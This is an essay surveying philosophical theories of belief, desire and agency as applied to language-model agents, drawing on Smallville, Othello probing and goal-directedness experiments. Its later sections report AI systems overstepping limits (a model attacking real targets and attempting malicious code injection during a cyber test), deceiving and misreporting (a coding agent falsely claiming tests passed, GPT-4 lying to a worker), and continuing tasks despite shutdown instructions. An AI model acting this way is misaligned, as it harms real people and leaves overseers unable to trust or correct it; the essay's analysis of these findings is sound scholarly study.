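A state can have content without being a belief or a desire. A road map represents Leeds as north of Leicester, but the map doesn't believe anything. So even if some of a machine's states are about the world, we still have to ask whether the machine believes or wants anything. Since 2023, philosophers have tried to answer this question by applying mostly pre-existing theories of belief and desire to agents built on language models.

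In 2023, Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are agents of this kind. Each resident is a program that uses a language model, GPT-3.5. The program describes the resident's surroundings to the model in English, and the model's replies determine what the resident does. Each resident has a written backstory and a file, the memory stream, where the program records the resident's observations as English sentences. Because the file grows long, the program has the model rate how important each memory is and pick out the relevant ones. The model also draws general conclusions from the memories, including about the resident's values and friendships, and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise as things happen.

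One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident went around the town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

### One agent and several theories

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered whether the party planner has beliefs and desires under each of the main theories. They took its beliefs to be sentences in the memory stream, and its desires to be sentences there that begin "You desire that". Their conclusions are roughly as follows.

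| Theory | What believing or wanting requires | Verdict on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | Tending to act in ways that would get one what one wants if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretation | Behaving in ways that beliefs and desires explain well | Yes |
| Inner representations | Having internal states with the right content, which cause behaviour as we expect beliefs and desires to | Yes |
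| Functional role, unspecified | Having states that play the right part in the whole system | None until someone says which part |
| Functional role, from everyday psychology | Having states that do what we ordinarily take beliefs and desires to do | Yes |
| Functional role, from the science of human minds | Having states that work as scientists find human beliefs and desires to work | Perhaps no |
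| Dispositions that include experiences | Tending to have certain conscious experiences as well as to act and reason in certain ways | Borderline, if the planner is not conscious |
| Pleasure | For desire, tending to feel pleasure when one seems to have what one wants | No desires, if the planner is not conscious |

The dispositional theory defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so a few actions will fit many combinations of the two. The planner may want a party, or it may want to be popular and believe that a party will make it so. We could find out more by having the other residents say that they hate parties. The theory also gives us reason to doubt that the planner's beliefs are just the sentences in its file. A sentence that the program never retrieves has no effect on what the planner does. The planner can also act on the fact that parties need guests even if the file doesn't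 mention it, because the model supplies such knowledge.

For interpretationists, the goal of holding a party explains why the planner had many conversations that otherwise have little in common, and Bennett required this kind of explanation for attributing a want. We still have to interpret the planner even though we can read its goal in the backstory. Knowing the goal helps us predict what the planner will do only if we assume that it will do what makes sense for someone with that goal, and to assume this is to take the intentional stance.

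The case that the planner has beliefs and desires is less secure under representationalism. Jerry Fodor required beliefs and desires to have causal powers, to behave largely as common sense expects, and to be true or false, or at least open to similar assessment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in the file meet all these conditions, so the planner's language of thought is English. But if those sentences have their meanings only because of how people use English, as Searle would say, then the planner's states have only derived intentionality, and Fodor wanted to explain original intentionality.

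David Lewis showed how everyday psychology could specify a functional role. We collect platitudes about belief and desire, such as that people who want a party and believe guests come only if invited tend to invite some. We then replace "want" and "believe" with blanks, and ask whether any states of the planner could fill them and make the platitudes true. The planner does well on this test because its designers arranged its files to work this way. If we take the role from the science of human minds instead, the planner may not qualify, because its insides are so unlike ours. Ned Block called such theories chauvinist because they use human beings as the model and would also rule out intelligent Martians.

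Eric Schwitzgebel's theory includes experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so an unconscious planner would be a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. This is persuasive, since it would be odd to say we couldn't tell whether aliens who had come to negotiate over minerals wanted any. Against the pleasure theory, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that someone might act purely from duty and get no pleasure from it.

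The dispositional theory also faces a difficulty that does not directly involve consciousness. Warren Quinn imagined a man who, for no reason, turns on every radio he sees that is off. Chris Heathwood would say that the man is disposed to turn radios on but not genuinely attracted to doing so, and that only attraction matters to how well someone's life goes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent may be genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way to the action from its basic goals. By this test, the planner is attracted to inviting guests. But the test does not apply to the planner's basic goal, which it simply found in its backstory. Quinn's man could also reason carefully about how to reach a radio on a high shelf and still be just as compulsive.

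### What the network represents

Anyone can read the planner's file, but most of the computation happens inside the language model. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the model's activations, the temporary patterns of activity in the network as it processes a text, represent the world. Their case that they do rests partly on treating training as a kind of selection. They also argue that activations carry information, affect what the model does, support sensible reasoning and share the structure of what they represent.

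Their main example is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Li and colleagues did not give the model the rules or a description of the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

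This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. The activations might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from it. To test whether the model uses the information, the researchers altered the activations that the probe relied on, as if a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Similarly, if changing a model's representation of "these" in "I ate these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely than "apples" as the next word, that is evidence that the model uses the representation.

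The model could also handle games with an opening move it had not seen in training. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a model trained only on games that used three of them did equally well on games that used the fourth. In another experiment, researchers showed GPT-3 the numbers computers use for various reds, and it could then predict the numbers for blues. It had apparently learned from text how colours are related.

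Some evidence is less favourable. Other researchers concluded that the Othello model relies on many narrow rules rather than a few general ones, and some language models that learned that A is B could not infer that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such models may still have representations, but very complex ones that depend heavily on context. They also say that a system can meet the conditions for representation to varying degrees, and they think language models meet them better than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

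The experiments with altered activations are strong evidence that the model has a state that tracks the board and guides its output, but they do not settle exactly what that state is about. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves note that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar, allowing only some sequences of moves. One could therefore say that the state is about a board or only about sequences of symbols, much as one can say that the frog's state is about flies or about small dark things. On either reading, the model would need more than this representation to have a belief.

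### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

Most theories also require a believer to have stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing only text can count as acting, since a person who only ever sent text could still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails.

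Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless give three reasons for caution about such agents. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may give the agents only shallow tendencies that depend on how someone words a request. The first reason is weak, since a lawyer can want to win a case even though her client decided to bring it. The second doesn't apply to agents that keep files, as the party planner does, and even someone who forgot everything overnight could still want things during the day.

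The last reason is more serious. If a small change in wording changes what an agent pursues, a goal cannot explain much of its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent, so a session playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another session is writing. This explains differences between sessions but not instability within one. If rewording a request mid-session reverses the agent's goal, we would have to divide the session into agents that last only a few sentences.

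The other reply is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe in order to achieve that goal. This could be true, but nearly any answer might please somebody, so the explanation is useful only if it rules something out. For instance, it could predict that the model will tell people with different opinions different things about the same facts. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether language models have sufficiently stable dispositions remains an open question.

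They also discuss an argument based on Grace Helton's view that we have a belief only if we can change it in response to strong evidence against it. On this argument, a model might not have beliefs because its weights stay fixed after training. However, a model can take account of a correction for the rest of a conversation, even if the next conversation begins without it. The party planner can also change the next day's plan when a guest is ill, because a sentence saying so stays in its file.

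### Quasi-beliefs

Many practical questions about AI do not require us to decide what a belief really is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore introduces the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system quasi-believes that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes that *p*, and quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists think that to believe that *p* is just to meet this condition. Chalmers uses the condition only to define his new terms, and calls his position quasi-interpretivism.

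The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether these states are real beliefs. By this definition, people have quasi-beliefs too. Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when half of them failed. We can find out whether it quasi-believes the report by seeing whether it goes on to repair the code, without first settling whether it has a mind.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers's admission that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon complains that the new terms therefore bring us little closer to understanding language models. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, might count as quasi-wanting to know more about its users, yet talking to a current model seems different in kind. He thinks we must eventually determine whether a model has a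 belief or only a quasi-belief.

Congdon is right that the terms postpone this question, but they were meant to. Postponing it does no harm when we only want to predict what a system will do, but it matters when something depends on whether a desire is real. If we pick up the vacuum cleaner before it has finished the floor, we frustrate a quasi-desire but do the machine no wrong. So the fact that a language model has quasi-desires does not by itself show that it would be wrong to frustrate them.

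Congdon also objects that if we tell a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs may reverse at once, which makes them look more like predictions about the text than psychological states. He prefers to say that models predict and steer, rather than believe and desire. Chalmers thinks models are consistent enough overall for interpretation to work. One could also reply that the villain and the usual assistant are different characters, each with its own quasi-beliefs, but then we need to know what a character is.

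### Real agency and degrees of agency

Christian List wants to go further than Chalmers without making agency depend on an interpreter. As List reads Dennett, a system is an agent by definition if treating it as one helps us predict it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds instead that if we cannot explain a system well without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, this is evidence that it really is an agent. Similarly, we believe that gravity is real because we need it to explain how things move, though being real is not the same as being useful to physicists.

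One might object that we never need beliefs and goals to explain what a computer does, because its program and hardware determine everything it does. List replies that the same is true of people and their brains. When a committee member raises her arm, the best explanation is that she intended to vote yes. Without that intention she would not have raised her arm, and with it she would have raised it even if her neurons had been in a slightly different state. The exact state of her neurons is too specific to explain why she raises her arm in all these cases.

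The party planner meets this test rather well. If its designers had left the party out of the backstory, it presumably would not have invited people to one. If it had the goal but met the other residents in a different order, or phrased the invitations differently, it would still have invited them. The goal therefore explains something that a list of the model's calculations would not.

List's view gives human beings a smaller role than Dennett's does. For List, people judge whether there is evidence of agency, but their judgment doesn't make something an agent, so they may be wrong. But his view also leaves more to explain, because his definition of an agent relies on representations. Even if we need representations to explain the planner, we may not know what gives them their content.

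List asks whether a system is an agent, though he allows that agency can be richer or poorer. Leonard Dung doubts that a single scale is enough. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** is a tendency to seek or maintain certain states in varied conditions. Systems have more of it if they compare the values of possible outcomes, and less if they only repeat actions that have worked before.
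- **Autonomy** is the ability to act without someone else's prompting, and to learn rather than rely on what a designer built in.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning** is the ability to choose steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later.
- **Intentionality**, which here means acting for reasons, involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

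On Dung's account, a language model without tools has some goal-directedness but lacks autonomy and efficacy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it and then only produces text. Bacteria have at least a little of all three. One system is more of an agent than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. The party planner plans better than a bacterium but affects only a simulated town, which Dung would count as low efficacy, so neither is more of an agent than the other.

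This is more informative than a yes or a no, but the first dimension is harder to apply than it looks. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, since it doesn't seek or maintain any state, yet he says that large language models have the goal of predicting text accurately. After training, a model doesn't seek accurate predictions any more than a calculator seeks correct sums. If someone damages the network, nothing in it restores the accuracy of its predictions. The party planner is a clearer case, because it can invite other people if some guests decline.

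### Which thing would have the goals

A claim that "the AI" wants something can leave unclear what the AI is. *The Artificial Self* argues that several boundaries are coherent, including ones around the model, a single instance of it, or the persona it presents. List holds that the agent is the whole system that the computer runs, rather than the computer, just as a person, rather than her brain, decides how to vote.

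Smallville shows why the language model is a poor candidate for what has the goal. The same model generated every resident's behavior, and each resident had its own goals. If the model had all these goals, it might want both to hold the party and to stay away from it. If someone replaced the model overnight with another of similar ability but kept the planner's file, the invitations would continue in the morning. If someone kept the model but erased the file and backstory, nobody would be planning a party. The goal therefore seems to belong to the planner, which consists of the file and whatever model is using it. But the planner's general knowledge about parties comes from the model, so its beliefs and goals may depend on different parts of the system.

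A chatbot's boundary is less obvious. According to Congdon, Chalmers rejects the model because it is only a set of numbers and does nothing until a computer runs it. He rejects any particular hardware because one machine handles many conversations, and a conversation can move between machines. He also rejects a running copy spread over several machines, because a company may switch models halfway through a conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to. He settles on the thread, a series of brief runs, each of which receives a record of the conversation from the one before.

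Congdon imagines switching between two companies' models at every token, and expects the replies would still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist, they last no longer than a single token. But Chalmers's definition of a thread requires only that each run receive the record of what came before, so switching models would not break a thread, though it may make us wonder whether a thread is enough for a mind.

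Jonathan Birch thinks that a companion who is present throughout a conversation with a chatbot is an illusion. The chatbot's first reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, and only a written record connects them. A doctor who takes over a patient and reads the notes does not become the previous doctor.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that two doctors differ in their memories and temperaments, while two running copies of a model are exact duplicates. This reply does not help if a company sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, because those models are not duplicates. They therefore argue that Birch has looked for the mind in the wrong place, and that the character persists, existing in the conversation and not inside any model.

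They start from a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can use the Queen's wish to keep order at court to predict what she will do. But we don't need to suppose there are four minds at the table, because Roberta's and Callum's beliefs and desires explain everything the Queen and Cadenza do. Those beliefs and desires also explain what happens when Roberta makes the Queen act out of character and Callum interrupts the game to complain.

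Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because there is no mind behind it that could explain what it does. Many models may contribute to one conversation, and there is some evidence that a trained model asked to continue text outside a conversation shows no coherent psychology. They also argue that the character is not merely imagined by the user, as Wilson is, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in *Cast Away*. If the man's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next, whereas two users who make the same prediction about a chatbot can see whether it was right and correct it in the same way. They conclude that such characters plausibly have minds on Dennett's view, where beliefs are real patterns in behaviour.

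The number of models involved does not support this conclusion. If five players took turns as the Queen and left one another notes, we would not say that the Queen had acquired a mind. Keeling and Street's argument depends on the claim that the models have no beliefs or desires that would explain the character's behaviour. If a model does have the stable goal of pleasing its users, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it may, then the character is like the Queen, whose behaviour is explained by the beliefs and desires of whoever plays her. Keeling and Street also do not defend interpretationism, so anyone who rejects it can accept their claims about patterns and still deny that the character has a mind.

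### The sceptics

Many philosophers reject interpretationism, partly because it seems to imply that too many things have minds. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it implies too many mental states in artificial systems. The theory does not imply that everything has mental states, since we gain nothing by treating a volleyball as a thinker. But Block's machine is a problem for the theory, because it looks up all its replies in a table and yet is as easy to interpret as a person.

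Interpretationists can respond to the objection that we can interpret too many things by adding a condition. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, William Child distinguishes a pure version of the view, on which anything interpretable has beliefs, from a supplemented version, on which being interpretable is enough only when certain background conditions hold. One such condition would exclude lookup tables. The party planner meets it, since nobody wrote out its conversations in advance. A sceptic about the planner must therefore require something else, such as consciousness, a certain history or being alive, and give a reason for requiring it. The objection is a good reason to add some condition, but it doesn't favour any of these in particular.

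*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people treat AI systems as human. It finds "no strong evidence" that these systems have the intentionality, or the kinds of agency, that people attribute to them. People have made such attributions before. Viewers of a short film saw moving triangles and circles as characters chasing and fearing one another, and users of the chatbot ELIZA thought it understood them. Language is an especially strong cue to treat something as human, because until recently only people could produce it fluently. Cappelen and Dever argue that ELIZA soon stops seeming like a speaker, while current models do not. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance may only make the illusion stronger.

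These cases show that our impression of a mind is poor evidence on its own, but it could still be right about language models, just as people who see faces in clouds can still be right about faces in a crowd. We learned that ELIZA understood nothing by asking it further questions and reading its program. In the Othello experiments, researchers similarly tried to look inside a model. Freire and colleagues accept that altering the model's representation of the board affected its moves, but argue that structured representations do not amount to knowledge or understanding in the human sense. That is true, though a system might believe or want something in a way that is not human.

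Freire and colleagues also hold that taking the intentional stance toward something assumes nothing about what it is really like. List and Chalmers could both agree that interpreting something as a believer does not by itself make it one. But Dennett held that anything we can reliably interpret as a believer over a wide range of behaviour really is one, so a critic cannot answer him just by saying that we only interpret models that way. The critic has to show that the interpretation fails, or that belief requires more than reliable interpretation.

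Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, but whose objectives still depend on human design and use. They intend the term to avoid attributing human-like intentions or moral responsibility to such systems. The party planner fits this description, and it also has goals in List's sense if its file really represents a party. That is still a question about content, and we can't settle it by pointing to the planner's success in inviting people or to how easily we can interpret it.

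## What experiments on AI goals can and cannot show, 2024 to 2026

On nearly every theory of goals, a goal makes some difference to what a system does. We can measure that difference without asking whether the system is like us. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a score based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when they help us predict it. Roughly, the score is how much better we can predict the system's choices from a goal than by chance.

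In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a passage with cheese at one end, as often on the left as on the right. It can tell where the cheese is, and it goes one way or the other. Since a mouse might want cheese and still make mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider every rate of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have. For each rate they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse, and they keep the prediction that fits best. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction is just that it will do so with probability *p*, while chance gives each direction a half. The score in bits is then

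*p* log₂(*p* / 0.5) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*) / 0.5).

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A mouse that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that goes either way equally often scores 0 bits.

A score of 1 bit means that the goal makes the mouse's behaviour twice as probable as chance does. A second mouse that makes ten right choices out of ten scores 10 bits, which means the goal makes its behaviour 1,024 times as probable. The second mouse may not want cheese any more than the first, but we have more evidence about it, and MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence. The formula also gives 1 bit to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, though they note that one could make such scores negative.

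In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal. The new measure shows how well that interpretation works, so it fits Dennett's theory best. Like his theory, it counts even simple devices as goal-directed, and a thermostat that always switches the boiler on in a cold room gets the highest possible score.

### Who picks the goal

The mouse's score does not depend on how much it resembles a person, but people still choose which variables to record and which goals to try. A mouse seeking cheese could look aimless if nobody recorded where the cheese was. If we let a system's own actions count as its goal, any system that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the highest score, so MacDermott and colleagues conclude that there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

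One of their experiments shows how the choice of goal can matter. A simulated agent crosses a grid of 40 squares to reach a goal in one corner. As the researchers made the goal larger, the best possible behaviour scored lower, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. They then had a program search for the goal that best predicted the same behaviour. The score for that goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. The goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour was therefore narrower than the one the researchers had used to work out that behaviour. An interpretationist has some reason to say that the agent's goal was the narrower one, while a theory that bases goals on history would favour the larger.

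*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The paper gives the example of a mouse going after a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and it might or might not still go if it could not eat until later. Looking inside the mouse may not settle what it wants. If externalism applies to goals, the mouse might be aware only of searching for something yellow and yet be searching for cheese, because of where it lives and what it has learned.

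The score does depend on the goals we try, as they say, but it can still be a fact about the mouse, just as the length of a table's side is a fact about the table even though someone chose which side to measure. Once we have chosen two candidate goals, the mouse's behaviour determines which one predicts it better, no matter who does the calculation. Deciding how finely to describe the goal is a harder problem, and it is the same one we had with the frog. We can offer the mouse yellow plastic and see what happens, but this kind of experiment can only distinguish between goals that somebody thought to test against each other.

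Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. They take this to suggest that goals are not directly encoded in networks. That seems too strong, because the weights determine how a network performs, and running each network on both tasks would presumably reveal which one it had learned. The experiment is better evidence that the same goal can take different forms in different systems, as functionalists have long argued.

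### Trying and being able

A poor chess player may want to win as much as a good one. A measure based on success alone would confuse the two things, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare each model with what it could have done itself:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

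In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would average several readings. If a random pair of blocks makes a tower of 15 centimetres, and the model reaches 16 when it could have reached 17 by measuring as well as it can, it scores 0.5. The researchers tested how well the model can measure separately, by asking it only to estimate a block's height.

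All eight models took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro read each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

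These models were current in the spring of 2025, so their scores are no guide to what models do now. A more lasting result is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. This is some evidence that models have the fairly stable tendencies that dispositional theories of desire require. But Everitt and colleagues tested only how hard a model pursued the goal in its prompt. A model that had also been trained to finish quickly might stop measuring because it was pursuing that other goal.

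### Looking for a map inside the agent

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through mazes drawn in text, and trained a probe to reconstruct each maze from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

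The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the reconstructed map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. Many apparent lapses may therefore have been sensible steps by something with a poor idea of its surroundings, which is how Davidson's interpreter would explain them. The figure is only limited evidence for this, because a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and overall the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the map did.

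Representationalists also require that a model's internal map cause its moves. When researchers altered the Othello model's representation of the board, its moves changed to match. Arghal and colleagues could change their model's behavior only by altering its activations at every layer at once, and they consider the causal link an open question.

Arghal and colleagues also put a key that opened nothing into some of the mazes. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of its runs, and three-quarters of its moves off the best route were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model's past explains its behaviour better than the goal in its prompt does, much as a frog's past explains why it snaps at a pellet as if it were a fly. The comparison is inexact because the frog's ancestors ate flies, while the model had probably only read about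 keys.

Other researchers still start from human intention. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test based on what courts and philosophers look for when they decide whether someone meant to do something. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then average the scores. The test is meant to determine how much supervision the system needs, not whether it has a mind, and nobody has yet validated it. Averaging also hides differences that matter for supervision. A system that scores 4 for volition and 0 for foresight gets the same average as one that scores 2 for both, if their other scores match, but most of us would watch the first more closely.

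### What happened with the apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists believed they had taught apes to use language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee called Nim, but Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, nearly all repeating a demand for an orange. When Terrace went through recordings of every session, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

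Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming" has made mistakes similar to those of earlier research on ape language. A system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. They say that many studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, never specify what would count as scheming, and describe the results in terms of what the model wanted or understood. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out machines. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers and reported that the models did so, which is what we should expect of models that follow instructions.

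Some of the alarm comes from the stories researchers build around their tests. If a model is told to finish its sums at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on with the sums, the result sounds sinister. Summerfield and colleagues point out that it has the same form as a result in which a model is told to recommend one dessert, hears that another is better, and sometimes recommends the other. Their comparison holds when the model only occasionally wavers. But if a model nearly always chose to keep running, whatever the story and however the instructions were worded, that would be evidence of a preference that the dessert experiment could not explain.

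This criticism also applies to measures like the one in the mouse example. MacDermott and colleagues test whether a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, which is an easy test to pass. To show that a model has a goal of its own, the goal must also explain the model's behaviour better than more ordinary explanations do, such as that the model is doing what the prompt suggests. Interpretationists should accept this, since they hold that we can ascribe a goal only when it explains more than its rivals do.

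Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that models may scheme, and they concede that models, unlike apes, are becoming more capable every few months. Models are also easier to experiment on, because researchers can run the same model a thousand times and change a single sentence in its instructions, which they could not do with a chimpanzee such as Nim.

### Belief and desire at once

Even with good controls, it is hard to infer what a language model believes or wants from what it does. We can often infer what an animal believes from its behavior because we know what it wants. If a hungry dog noses at a closed bag, it probably thinks there is food inside. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we know neither the beliefs nor the wants of language models, and they call the attribution of either "very underdetermined".

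The coding agent that wrongly reports that all its tests passed may want to tell the truth and believe that they did. It may just as well know that half of them failed and want the user's approval. Both explanations fit the report, even if we call the states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

Smith and colleagues found such ambiguities in tests that researchers use as examples of deception. In one, the prompt gives the model the role of a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing a novel. In another, the prompt says that a right answer will help the user build a weapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then said that the error was deliberate, which would not deceive the user.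 When a prompt told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it maintained this so firmly under questioning that Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what it believed.

Davidson faced a similar problem with belief and meaning, and he solved it by assuming that speakers are mostly right and mostly rational. The same assumption is less helpful here, because it gives us reason to expect a model to pursue its goals sensibly but doesn't let us identify those goals. Dennett inferred the goals of living things from their needs, but a model may not have any needs.

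Smith and colleagues take Dennett's view of belief and accept that in some cases there may be no fact about which of several similar beliefs a system has. A representationalist would say there is a fact inside the model that the evidence has not revealed. On either view, changing the circumstances helps. For example, if we tell the coding agent that someone else is about to rerun the tests, the agent has no reason to alter its report if it believes the report is true. Smith and colleagues also suggest studying models that act as well as talk, because their actions can contradict what they say.

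### Doing what it says is harmful

In July 2026 a test by the UK AI Security Institute produced a contradiction of this sort. The institute had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software that a real person maintained, though no harm resulted.

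Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and asked the model about it directly. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. While attacking, it often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. They found similar results with other companies' models.

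UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it wrongly believed nobody was there, and it makes the talk of simulation look more like an excuse than a reason. But the model may not have believed the researchers, which is the problem of two unknowns again.

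The finding is awkward for the view that a belief is a single disposition to speak and act in a certain way. Mythos 5 was disposed to say that the attack was harmful, but not to hold back. People can be like this too. When a driver sincerely says that speeding is dangerous and speeds anyway, we conclude that he believes it but cares more about being on time. The same could be true of the model, or the question may have prompted an answer that never influenced its conduct. To decide between these explanations, one would have to find out whether anything in the model carries the judgement from one situation to the other.

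The result also bears on Frankfurt's account of what makes a goal one's own. We cannot infer that a model disowns the goal that leads it to attack just because it condemns the attack when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad conduct seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### Whether trained character carries over

Developers try to give models a settled character, which should appear even in situations unlike those used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied this in older Claude models. After a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that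 behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

A theory based on history can easily explain this last result. Training on the test cases rewarded whatever produced good answers to them, so a narrow habit was enough. Advising other people requires a tendency that applies to many situations, and training on such advice seems to have produced one. Goldstein and Levinstein left open whether language models have dispositions stable enough for belief and desire, and here at least one kind of training made them more stable.

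The general picture is less encouraging. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the report by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found training that did not generalize. Together, the two reports suggest that whether a model has a stable character depends on how its developers trained it, so a finding about one model may not hold for the next.

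A disposition that appears only in certain settings is still a disposition. Many people are patient at work and short-tempered at home, and we can describe them accurately if we mention the setting. A dispositional theory can describe models the same way. But if there were so many settings that we had to list them one by one, the description would no longer explain anything.

### Two kinds of human-centred bias

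Summerfield and colleagues warn against seeing too much of ourselves in machines. In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe the opposite risk and distinguish two ways people may underrate a system because they judge it by human standards.

One mistake is to conclude from a failure that the system lacks an ability, when something else caused the failure. A language model may give the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one and still answer badly when asked which is grammatical, because the question requires it to talk about language as well as use it. We would not say that a child who misunderstood the instructions could not count. Arghal and colleagues let their model see the whole maze to avoid this sort of problem. Language models did badly in mazes they could see only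 in part, and it would have been hard to tell whether they lacked the goal or the skill.

The other bias is to dismiss a success because the system achieved it in an unfamiliar way. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2, had learned to turn numbers into angles and combine the angles. Schools don't teach this method, but it works for every pair of numbers, and it would be strange to deny that the network can do the sums. The theories of belief and desire that Block called chauvinist have this bias built in.

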